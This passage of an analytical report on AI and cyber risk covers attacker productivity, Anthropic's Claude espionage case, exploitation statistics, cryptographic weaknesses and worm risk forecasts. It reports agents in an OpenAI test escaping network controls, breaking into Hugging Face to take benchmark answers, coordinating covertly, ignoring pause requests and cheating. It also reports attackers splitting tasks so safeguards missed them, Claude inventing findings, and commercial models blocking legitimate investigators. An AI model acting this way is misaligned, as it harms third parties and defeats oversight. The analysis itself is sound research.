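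Cheaper labor matters even to people who already have the skills. Saxe offers a rough comparison with programmers, whom he thinks coding agents have made about three times as productive. If criminals became three times as productive at breaking into networks, the number of attacks might still not triple. Suppose breaking in takes 40 percent of a gang's working time, and the rest goes to choosing victims, negotiating ransoms and laundering money. The gang's output would then rise by a factor of:

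1 / (0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 1.36

The increase is only 36 percent, far less than threefold, because the other steps still take as long as before. Better emails did not transform phishing for the same reason. The gain would be larger if AI also sped up those other steps, or if the gang's most skilled members had been the bottleneck.

Even a modest increase in cybercrime would be costly. Saxe cites estimates that cybercrime costs between $500 billion and $1 trillion a year, and guesses that it has grown by about 10 percent a year. The totals are very uncertain, but if they are anywhere near right, a further 20 percent increase would add at least $100 billion a year in diffuse harm.

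Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest part of the problem to assess. The Decoder reports that UK AISI tested two leading Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities were four to seven months behind those of closed models. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them on private computers. Saxe says a machine small enough for a bedroom can already run a model fairly close to the frontier.

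Once an open-weight model catches up with an older closed model, the closed model's marginal risk is small, since attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere, and restricting it achieves less. But what attackers can already do has increased, so the total risk can be higher even if each new model adds little.

Developers also cannot see what people do with models that run on private computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may avoid those models because Anthropic can see how they are misused. Anthropic's data probably understate what those attackers do. The data may also misrepresent who benefits from AI, because careless attackers are easier to catch.

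Investigators can recover some of this information from the victims' side. Google did not believe that the criminals with the two-factor exploit had used Gemini, its own model, but it could tell from the code they left behind that they had used an AI. A careful attacker could have deleted the telltale comments in that code in a few minutes.

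## Speed, scale and agents acting alone

A gang that uses AI to write exploits faster still needs people to direct each attack. People who count cyber among catastrophic risks worry more about attacks that need few people or none. They claim that AI agents can carry out an attack with little direction, act faster than defenders respond, and attack many targets at once. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an attack can have one of these features without the others. WannaCry, which used no AI, spread around the world within hours with nobody guiding it, but it could do only what its makers had programmed. An AI agent can in principle adapt to each network it enters.

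### An espionage campaign that AI mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it found and notified the victims and the authorities.

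The attackers had built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. A person reviewed the results and approved the next step at a few points, such as before Claude used an exploit or copied data out.

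Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. If each intrusion needed ten minutes of review every four hours, one operator could in theory supervise 24 at once. The real number would be lower, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

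Security researchers outside Anthropic criticized the report for giving them too little to check. It names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic says it estimated the AI's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not show the calculation. It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the work of building the attack program, which may have taken skilled people a long time.

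The group used mostly free, standard hacking tools. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now run similar attacks, but this campaign is weak evidence for that because the group was well resourced and professional. The cases of the lone hacktivist and the Hunan students whom Anthropic caught in 2026 are better evidence.

The known harm was the theft of data, including account details and system configurations. The group also seems to have passed its continuing access to other teams. An intruder with such access could later destroy data, but Anthropic does not report that anyone did. A state with enough staff could have run the same campaign without AI, so although the campaign is good evidence that agents can save labor, it is poor evidence that they cause a new level of harm. Unlike users of open-weight models, the attackers also depended on a company that could see their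 requests and cut them off.

### Agents that attacked without instructions

In July 2026, agents chose a target themselves, a step that people had handled in the Chinese campaign. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. The models were attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark on turning flaws into exploits. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. An internal research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

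According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on July 10 an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face account owners had exposed publicly. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access, or close to it, on several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of servers, obtained limited private data and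 copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform.

Fortune (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face "the first significant autonomous AI hack", and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The attack is much stronger evidence of autonomy than the espionage campaign, because no person picked the victim or approved the break-in. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and divided up the search for exploits and credentials. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

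The agents were better at carrying out actions than at deciding which ones to take. Some interfered with others' work and ignored requests to pause. Most had already obtained the correct flags by cheating, but kept going because they had read that the benchmark also required proof of the right method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for that proof, so the later stages of the attack could not have raised their scores.

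The harm was almost certainly far below any catastrophe threshold, but this is weak evidence of how much harm such agents could do. These agents were looking for test answers, and an attacker who wanted to destroy data might have used the same access to do much more damage. Hugging Face's response is more reassuring, because it detected the intrusion and began to contain it before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

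Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test and deactivate the model, because the agents were running on its own computers. Dubber and Lazar fear agents that copy themselves onto other people's machines and survive attempts to remove them, and this incident did not involve any. It still weakens the argument that deterrence will restrain the most capable attackers, because nobody at OpenAI had made a decision to attack that deterrence could have prevented.

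An outside attacker would also have to pay for the computing power. The agents that drove the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning, mostly on tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. That cost may fall quickly, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

### Racing the patch and the security staff

Speed helps an attacker break in by exploiting a flaw before the victim installs the patch. Once inside, a fast attacker can reach something valuable before the victim's security staff respond.

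The security company VulnCheck tracks flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), about 23 percent of the flaws it added in the first half of 2026 were already under attack when the public learned of them, so prompt patching could not have prevented those first attacks. VulnCheck also counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Better AI models had therefore not yet produced a visible rise.

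Verizon found that attackers now use AI to exploit known flaws within hours, when they once took months. This finding and VulnCheck's figure may both be true, though they seem to conflict. Verizon's finding concerns how fast attackers can be, while VulnCheck's figure counts how many flaws they used within a month, so it would not change if attackers started using the same flaws on the first day instead of the twentieth.

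Defenders have meanwhile become slower. Tenable (2026), another security company, reports from Verizon's study that the median time to install a patch rose from 32 days to 43. A simple calculation shows how the two delays combine:

Days of exposure = days until the patch is installed − days until attackers have an exploit

If a company patches after 43 days and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 23 days. If attackers need only one day, it is exposed for 42 days, nearly twice as long. Cutting the attackers' time further, from a day to an hour, adds less than a day of exposure, while the increase in patching time adds 11 days. While patching remains this slow, attackers gain most by going from weeks to days and little by going from days to minutes. Going from days to minutes would matter much more against a company that patched within two days.

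How much an attacker's speed matters after a break-in depends on how quickly people respond. In the Chinese campaign, Claude made several requests per second at its peak, far more than human operators could. The agents at Hugging Face moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

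Hugging Face also used AI to respond faster. An AI system had helped spot the intrusion, and others analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. This slowed the investigation, even though the agents being investigated had reduced safeguards themselves. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself.

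A fast attack threatens recovery mainly when it can reach the backups before anybody disconnects them. Even then, it may raise total losses only moderately. Lloyd's worst worm scenario, the only one in which backups are deleted, costs about a fifth more than the middle scenario.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

The clearest change in 2026 was the rise in recorded security flaws. The year's total had already passed 100,000 by November, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

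VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year show that attackers rarely use any given flaw, including those that AI helped to find. Project Glasswing, in the last row, is Anthropic's program for giving Mythos Preview to defenders.

| Flaws | Number recorded | Known to have been exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws, first half of 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% |
| Flaws that AI helped to find | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% |
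| Published flaws from Project Glasswing | 126 | 1 | 0.8% |

The 35,000 follows from the other two numbers in its row. The 495 are flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in those six months. Some of them are older, so the share is a ratio of two separate counts, not the proportion of one group of flaws that was exploited. A year earlier, the share was 1.9 percent.

Skeptics can reasonably cite these figures. Attackers ignored almost all known flaws before the surge and still do, so a shortage of flaws probably did not hold them back. VulnCheck presents its report as a check on headlines about AI-accelerated attacks, writing that actual exploitation "tells a more measured story". How companies record flaws also affects the numbers. A large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 appears to come mostly from security companies that began cataloging weaknesses in WordPress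 plugins, which are add-ons for websites.

But even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number they exploit rises with the total. If the share was still 1.4 percent when the total passed 100,000, attackers had exploited about 1,400 of the year's flaws, compared with 495 by the end of June. Evidence of exploitation also takes time to appear, because someone has to notice the attack and report it.

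The share also counts all flaws equally. Attackers needed only one flaw like EternalBlue to cause most of the worm damage of 2017, yet one such flaw among 100,000 would change the exploited share by only about 0.001 percentage points. The share helps a company decide how many patches to install quickly, but catastrophe depends on the rare flaw that gives attackers remote control of millions of machines.

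The number of unfixed flaws is more worrying than the number of exploited ones. By the middle of the year, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Glasswing, of which only 126 had become published entries. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent were marked as fixed, though some fixes may not have been added to the ledger yet.

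The gap partly supports the skeptics, because a finding that nobody has confirmed or fixed has done little for defenders or attackers. It may also mean that many of the findings are too minor to be urgent. But an unfixed flaw stays open to any attacker who finds it independently, and an attacker with a similar model might well do so. Garfinkel and Dafoe's toy example, in which more searching eventually helps the defenders, no longer applies if finding flaws becomes easy while fixing them still depends on a few volunteers. A project that receives 100 valid reports a week and fixes 60 would have a backlog of 2,080 known flaws after a year.

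In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter on cyber threats. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they warned organizations have only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water plants will face many threats as attacks become cheaper. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat sound urgent, but they also know more than most about what the models can do.

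The scale of an attack campaign matters for catastrophe mostly in combination with speed. If agents attacked 1,000 small water companies with a 10 percent chance of success at each, about 100 attacks would succeed. Spread over a year, that would be about two a week, which repair crews could handle. For the harm to be concentrated, the attacks would have to succeed at nearly the same time, before the first victims warned the others. Saxe thinks a hundred simultaneous attacks on a power grid, which would combine scale and speed, could have strategic effects in a war.

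### When many victims depend on the same thing

The 1,000 water companies might instead all run the same control software. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit that works against all of them, the expected number of successful attacks is still 100, but the actual number will be either 1,000 or zero.

| | Separate weaknesses | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successful attacks | 100 | 100 |
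| Likely outcomes | Almost always between 70 and 130 | None (90%) or all 1,000 (10%) |
| Chance of more than 500 | Practically zero | 10% |

Real systems fall between the two columns, since companies install patches at different times and configure the same software differently. But shared software, cloud services and encryption could turn diffuse harm into a single large event. The worms of 2017 spread through shared software, and so would the worm that Halstead and Righetti estimate could cost up to $150 billion today.

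The Hugging Face incident could have become such an event. Many people download models from the company, so if the agents had secretly altered popular ones, they could have harmed organizations they never attacked. NotPetya reached its first victims in a similar way, through an update to accounting software. Hugging Face's finding that nobody had tampered with its public models is probably the most important fact about the harm. But it isn't evidence that the agents were unable to tamper with them, because their goal didn't require it.

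#### The November outages

In November 2026, failures at several large organizations showed how much depends on a few providers. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage that began on November 11 and interrupted email and other workplace services worldwide. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems, and a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded planes for hours.

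The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them. The outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system during the same period. The outages are therefore not evidence of what attackers can do with AI.

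Accidental outages provide some evidence about how failures spread and end. One faulty service at Microsoft disrupted businesses worldwide, as CrowdStrike's faulty update had in 2024. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Goldstein (2026) argues that the absence of an attack is the frightening part. That is a fair point about fragility, but engineers repairing an accident have nobody working against them. An attacker could try to stop them from restoring the service, or break it again afterward. The outages give a rough idea of how many people one failure can affect, but almost no idea of how long a deliberate one would last.

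AI may have made such accidents more likely even without any attack. As models find more flaws, companies hurry to install patches, and a hurried patch can break something. Waiting 43 days gives attackers an opening, but installing every patch on the first day would leave no time for faults to show up on other people's computers first. The patching delay is therefore harder to shorten than the exposure calculation implies.

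#### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is perhaps the most widely shared foundation. It keeps bank passwords secret as they cross the internet, and it lets computers check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker adds a digital signature to the update, which only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. An attacker who could forge these signatures and had a way to deliver files could make malware look like a genuine update to every computer that trusted the maker.

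AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography in 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a single shared key, but it works only on a simplified version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither result affected any system in use.

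The December announcements were more serious. On December 2, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

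Outsiders therefore cannot judge how dangerous the weaknesses are. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Conflicting warnings that week had unsettled financial markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

A weakness in an encryption method can be a major discovery and still be useless to an attacker. Suppose that breaking a key by brute force takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, and somebody finds a method that is about a million (2²⁰) times faster:

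2¹²⁸ / 2²⁰ = 2¹⁰⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³² attempts

A machine that made a billion billion attempts per second would still need about ten million years. Only the labs and the government know whether the December weaknesses are more like this example or much closer to a practical attack. The official wording rules out only an "immediate and widespread" threat, so a threat that is narrow or a few years away remains possible.

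If a practical attack did appear, recovery would be harder than with an ordinary flaw, which a software maker can patch in its own program. A mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the method, and each owner has to find and replace the method. Some equipment cannot accept updates. Backups would not protect secrets, because attackers could read encrypted messages they had recorded years earlier. That would be a disaster for intelligence services and privacy. To cause catastrophic loss of life or economic damage, attackers would also have to use the weakness to disrupt something important before its owner switched methods.

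The government wants organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The December weaknesses do not affect the American standards for it, but separate research that Anthropic published the same week weakened the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break them but is now "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". Organizations are therefore replacing methods that have a known weakness with ones that look sound but are slightly less certain than before. The sensible response is to make the new methods easy to replace too, which the National Security Agency's guidance also stresses.

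Whether the switch happens in time depends on how fast institutions can move. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. But an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Google's target is 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

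Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing encryption, told Otto that the change will be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organizations short of money and staff. A small hospital or water company may not have a list of where it uses encryption, and it may have to wait for its equipment makers to act first.

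## Risk models and expert forecasts

A government that knows what AI models can do still does not know how much damage to expect from them. Somebody has to be able to carry out an attack and willing to do it, and the attack has to do enough damage to matter. A risk model estimates each of these and combines them. Halstead and Righetti have published one of the few such models for AI and cyberattacks. It covers only data-damaging worms, and for each of the five levels of attacker it starts with a simple product:

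Yearly chance of an attack (*p*) = ability × willingness

Ability is the chance that an attacker at that level could build a damaging worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker at that level would release a worm during the year if it could. The five results then combine as follows:

Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

If only two levels posed any threat, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of producing an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 19 percent. Adding the two chances would double-count the years in which both levels produced one. If a worm would do $10 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $1.9 billion a year.

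Halstead and Righetti find an AI model's marginal risk by doing the calculation with and without the help the model gives attackers. They count only the first major worm of the year, because a big attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and they could not tell which effect would be larger. The main calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

### Why elite exploits are the bottleneck

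The best evidence about what limits worms comes from the leak of the National Security Agency's exploits in April 2017. The leak was a natural experiment because it gave attackers free elite exploits while their skills and motives stayed the same. Within eleven weeks, North Korea had released WannaCry and Russia had released NotPetya. These are the only major worms since 2009 in the version of Johansmeyer's list that Halstead and Righetti used, which runs to 2023.

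Writing the exploit also seems to have taken more work than everything else. The agency's analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the code to exploit it. The part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files now sells for about $1,000, and the other software in the two worms was free. North Korea started working on WannaCry at least three months before its release. Nobody outside the agency or North Korea knows how many people worked on either job, so the comparison is only suggestive.

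Prices also suggest that lone hackers can't write elite exploits. If they could, the supply would make prices collapse, yet brokers still offer millions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost between $100,000 and $1 million to develop, at least ten times what a lone professional can spend on an operation. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 to anyone who could take over Android phones knowing only the phone number and email address, but received no valid entries.

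They also had an AI model sort through Google's list of 287 zero-days that attackers had used since 2020. The model identified about nine elite exploits, five of them from 2025. Governments or spyware companies had developed most of them, and none came from a hobbyist or a lone professional. Nobody outside the project has checked the model's choices, and the list includes only exploits that somebody caught.

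An elite exploit alone does not seem to be enough for a destructive worm. The leaked exploits were free to everyone, but no criminal gang or lone hacker built a comparable worm before most computers had the patch. WannaCry was full of errors even though state hackers wrote it. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed group used an elite exploit against Microsoft's Exchange email servers at tens of thousands of organizations. Microsoft thought the exploit could have been used in a worm, but no major worm followed. Ten days after the patch came out, 80 percent of the servers had it. A worm therefore also needs an attacker who wants to destroy data rather than steal it, and who acts within days.

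Elite exploits may not be necessary either. A worm could combine many weaker exploits, or infect the computers of people who visit a popular website. An AI agent could also rewrite the worm as it spread to get around defenses. Halstead and Righetti leave out all three methods, and they acknowledge that some may become possible before AI can write elite exploits. A developer that tested only for elite exploits could miss these methods.

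### Who could build a worm, and who would release it

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey other people. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 21 people responded, of whom eight were cybersecurity experts and 13 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. All 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded to a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026.

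The table shows estimates of ability and willingness from the second wave. Each cell gives Halstead and Righetti's central estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's. The ability figures are for a year of work, and the middle column is for an attacker who already has an elite exploit.

| Attacker | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the other steps | At least one willing to release a worm |
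|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| Level 2, lone professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
| Level 3, criminal or terrorist group | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| Level 4, state such as North Korea | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| Level 5, leading state | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

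Ability rises with resources, and the people most willing to release a worm are now the least able to build one. But in 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm took one person about two weeks to make and reached some 50 million computers. Individual hackers released between four and nine worms for destructive reasons from 1998 to 2005. Such attacks largely stopped after Microsoft began issuing regular patches and filtering email. If better security took away the hackers' ability but not their motives, AI could make them dangerous again.

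The largest disagreement is about criminal and terrorist groups. Halstead and Righetti think criminals have good reasons to avoid worms, which attract police attention and may hit the country that shelters them. The Ukrainian gang behind the 2008 Conficker worm infected about ten million computers but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had become too notorious. But there may be as many as 1,000 groups at this level, including terrorists, and only one of them has to decide that a worm is worth releasing.

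The disagreement matters a great deal once the figures are multiplied. A rough calculation from the central estimates gives these yearly chances of a worm without any further progress in AI:

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | Under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Level 3 | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| Level 4 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| Level 5 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
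| Any attacker | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Halstead and Righetti ran simulations that drew from the whole range of each estimate, so their results differ somewhat from these rougher figures. But the rough figures still show where the groups disagree. The groups agree almost exactly that the leading states can build worms, but their totals vary almost tenfold, and they expect different attackers.

History fits the lower figures better. Two worms in about 16 years is roughly 13 percent a year, or about 6 percent if they count as one event, which might be fairer because both came from the same leak. The experts' 32 percent for leading states implies an attack about every three years, but NotPetya is the only worm of this kind that a leading state has released since 1998. With four experts, one person's answer can also move the median a long way. If the answers were 10, 40, 80 and 90 percent, the median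 would be 60 percent, but changing the 80 to 45 would lower it to about 43.

### What happens if lone professionals get the ability

The survey asked about a hypothetical scenario that Halstead and Righetti call "Elite Exploit Uplift". In it, a study finds that 25 percent of lone professionals can write an elite exploit after three months of full-time work with an open-weight AI model that has no safeguards.

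Suppose there are 10,000 lone professionals, the low end of the estimated number. Using Halstead and Righetti's figures for ability, the expected number who could build a worm is:

Without AI: 10,000 × 0.1% × 8% = 0.8

With AI: 10,000 × 25% × 8% = 200

At the high end, with 100,000 professionals, the figures would be 8 and 2,000. These slightly understate the increase, because the hackers without AI have a year to write the exploit and those with AI have three months.

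The risk model assumes for simplicity that all attackers at a level are equally able, so the figure of two hundred people able to build a worm is not a count of people. On that assumption, 0.1 percent is the chance that every lone professional can write an elite exploit, not the share of them who can. The expected number is still 0.8, but it reflects a tiny chance that all 10,000 hackers are able and a near certainty that none are. The assumption also fits poorly with the imagined study, in which only a quarter of the hackers succeed.

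The choice between these readings changes the estimated risk more than most of the evidence does. Under the equal-ability assumption, the yearly chance of a worm from lone professionals in the AI scenario is 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7 percent. If only 200 particular hackers have the ability, at least one of those 200 must be willing. An 85 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 hackers is willing implies that about one in 5,300 is, provided each decides independently. The chance that the 200 include a willing hacker is then about 4 percent. But the 85 percent might instead reflect uncertainty about whether many hackers are willing or none are. In that case the chance of an attack could be close to 85 percent. Halstead and Righetti write in a footnote that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

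The 8 percent for the other steps may also be too low in a world with such a capable model. Writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general programming skill, so an AI that is good at one is probably good at the other. In Anthropic's data on banned accounts, two-thirds of the attackers had used Claude to write malware. If AI raised the 8 percent to 50 percent, 1,250 of the 10,000 hackers could build a worm. In the rough calculation from Halstead and Righetti's estimates, the yearly chance of a worm from any attacker would then rise from 4 percent to 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent if the figure stayed at 8 percent. A test of exploit writing alone would not show which figure is right.

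### What the respondents forecast

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the overall risk in 2026 directly rather than through ability and willingness. The table's baseline chances of a $10 billion worm follow from the reported increases, which were 3.5-fold for the median expert and threefold for the median superforecaster.

| Forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
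|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The respondents expected the risk to multiply, mostly because many more people would have the ability and those people show less restraint than states do. Some added that less skilled attackers are more likely to do enormous damage by accident.

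Halstead and Righetti have good reason not to believe the dollar figures for the baseline. Major worms did an average of around $1 billion of damage a year between 2009 and 2025, a tenth or less of what the respondents expected. Part of the excess probably comes from extreme outcomes. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1 percent chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Halstead and Righetti think the most one worm could do today is about $150 billion. They put more weight on their risk model, in which the AI scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year.

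The relative increase is more believable than the dollar totals, because it depends less on how people imagine the worst case. But the respondents did not reach it independently, since all had read a 16-page version of Halstead and Righetti's analysis, without its numerical estimates, and some of the experts had commented on drafts. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, not a representative sample. The respondents also could not discuss their answers, and nobody will be able to score their forecasts, because the study they were asked about did not take place.

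### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The default scenario, an open-weight model with no safeguards, is the worst case for misuse. Halstead and Righetti asked how much two other policies would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm. In the first, developers keep the models on their own servers, train them to refuse requests for exploits, and fix new jailbreaks as they appear. In the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers get an unrestricted model four months before it is released to everyone else with open weights.

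The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected either policy to reduce the risk, but individual estimates varied widely, and some respondents expected little effect. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, while more capable ones might get around the safeguards, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders to fix everything they found. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a real version of this policy, supports that doubt.

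The estimate for safeguards probably overstates their benefit. Respondents had to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 was much better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. But UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. With a gap that short, safeguards on closed models delay attackers by a few months, and their value depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

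A delay of that length could still help against worms in particular. Halstead and Righetti think that for widely used software, 90 percent of computers get a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. They expect a new exploit-writing model to raise the risk most during this period, since AI speeds up finding flaws and writing patches more than installing them. After six to twelve months, defenders should begin to benefit from new software that its makers tested with AI before release. Machines that never get patches would remain exposed, but a worm limited to those would have far fewer victims.

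### Why the capability forecasts now look late

The respondents expected Elite Exploit Uplift to be years away. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives 2031 as the median expert's date and 2029 as the median superforecaster's, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Both sets of forecasts are from the summer of 2025, when models could find flaws but were poor at exploiting them.

Less than a year later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One exploit it wrote remotely took complete control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system, with no action by the user. It meets every part of the definition of an elite exploit except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD. The model also wrote working exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. Those flaws already had patches, and Anthropic's own specialists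 ran the tests with large budgets.

Elite Exploit Uplift requires much more than one such exploit, because a quarter of ordinary professionals would have to succeed using a model that anyone can download. When Halstead and Righetti finished their report in mid-2026, they thought this had not happened but found it "difficult to rule out" for an unrestricted open-weight model at Mythos's level. They now call the survey's dates conservative. The open-weight model Kimi K3 wrote no full exploits in the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, so open-weight models still lagged in exploit writing at that point. If they remain less than a year behind, one will match Mythos Preview well before 2029. The old forecasts are therefore no longer a reason to wait, although it is uncertain whether such a model would enable a quarter of professionals working alone to succeed.

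### Bayesian networks and other risk models

Developers' thresholds mostly describe abilities and leave out the rest of the risk calculation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the thresholds companies have published. Amazon's threshold is a model that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. This is close to Elite Exploit Uplift but gives no success rate or time limit. Magic, a smaller developer, is more exact about cost, since one of its criteria is a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can apply without a risk model.

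Jackson and colleagues argue that such thresholds often rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with little evidence behind them. They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show how uncertain quantities affect one another. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. New evidence, such as a test score or a real attack, updates the probabilities throughout the network.

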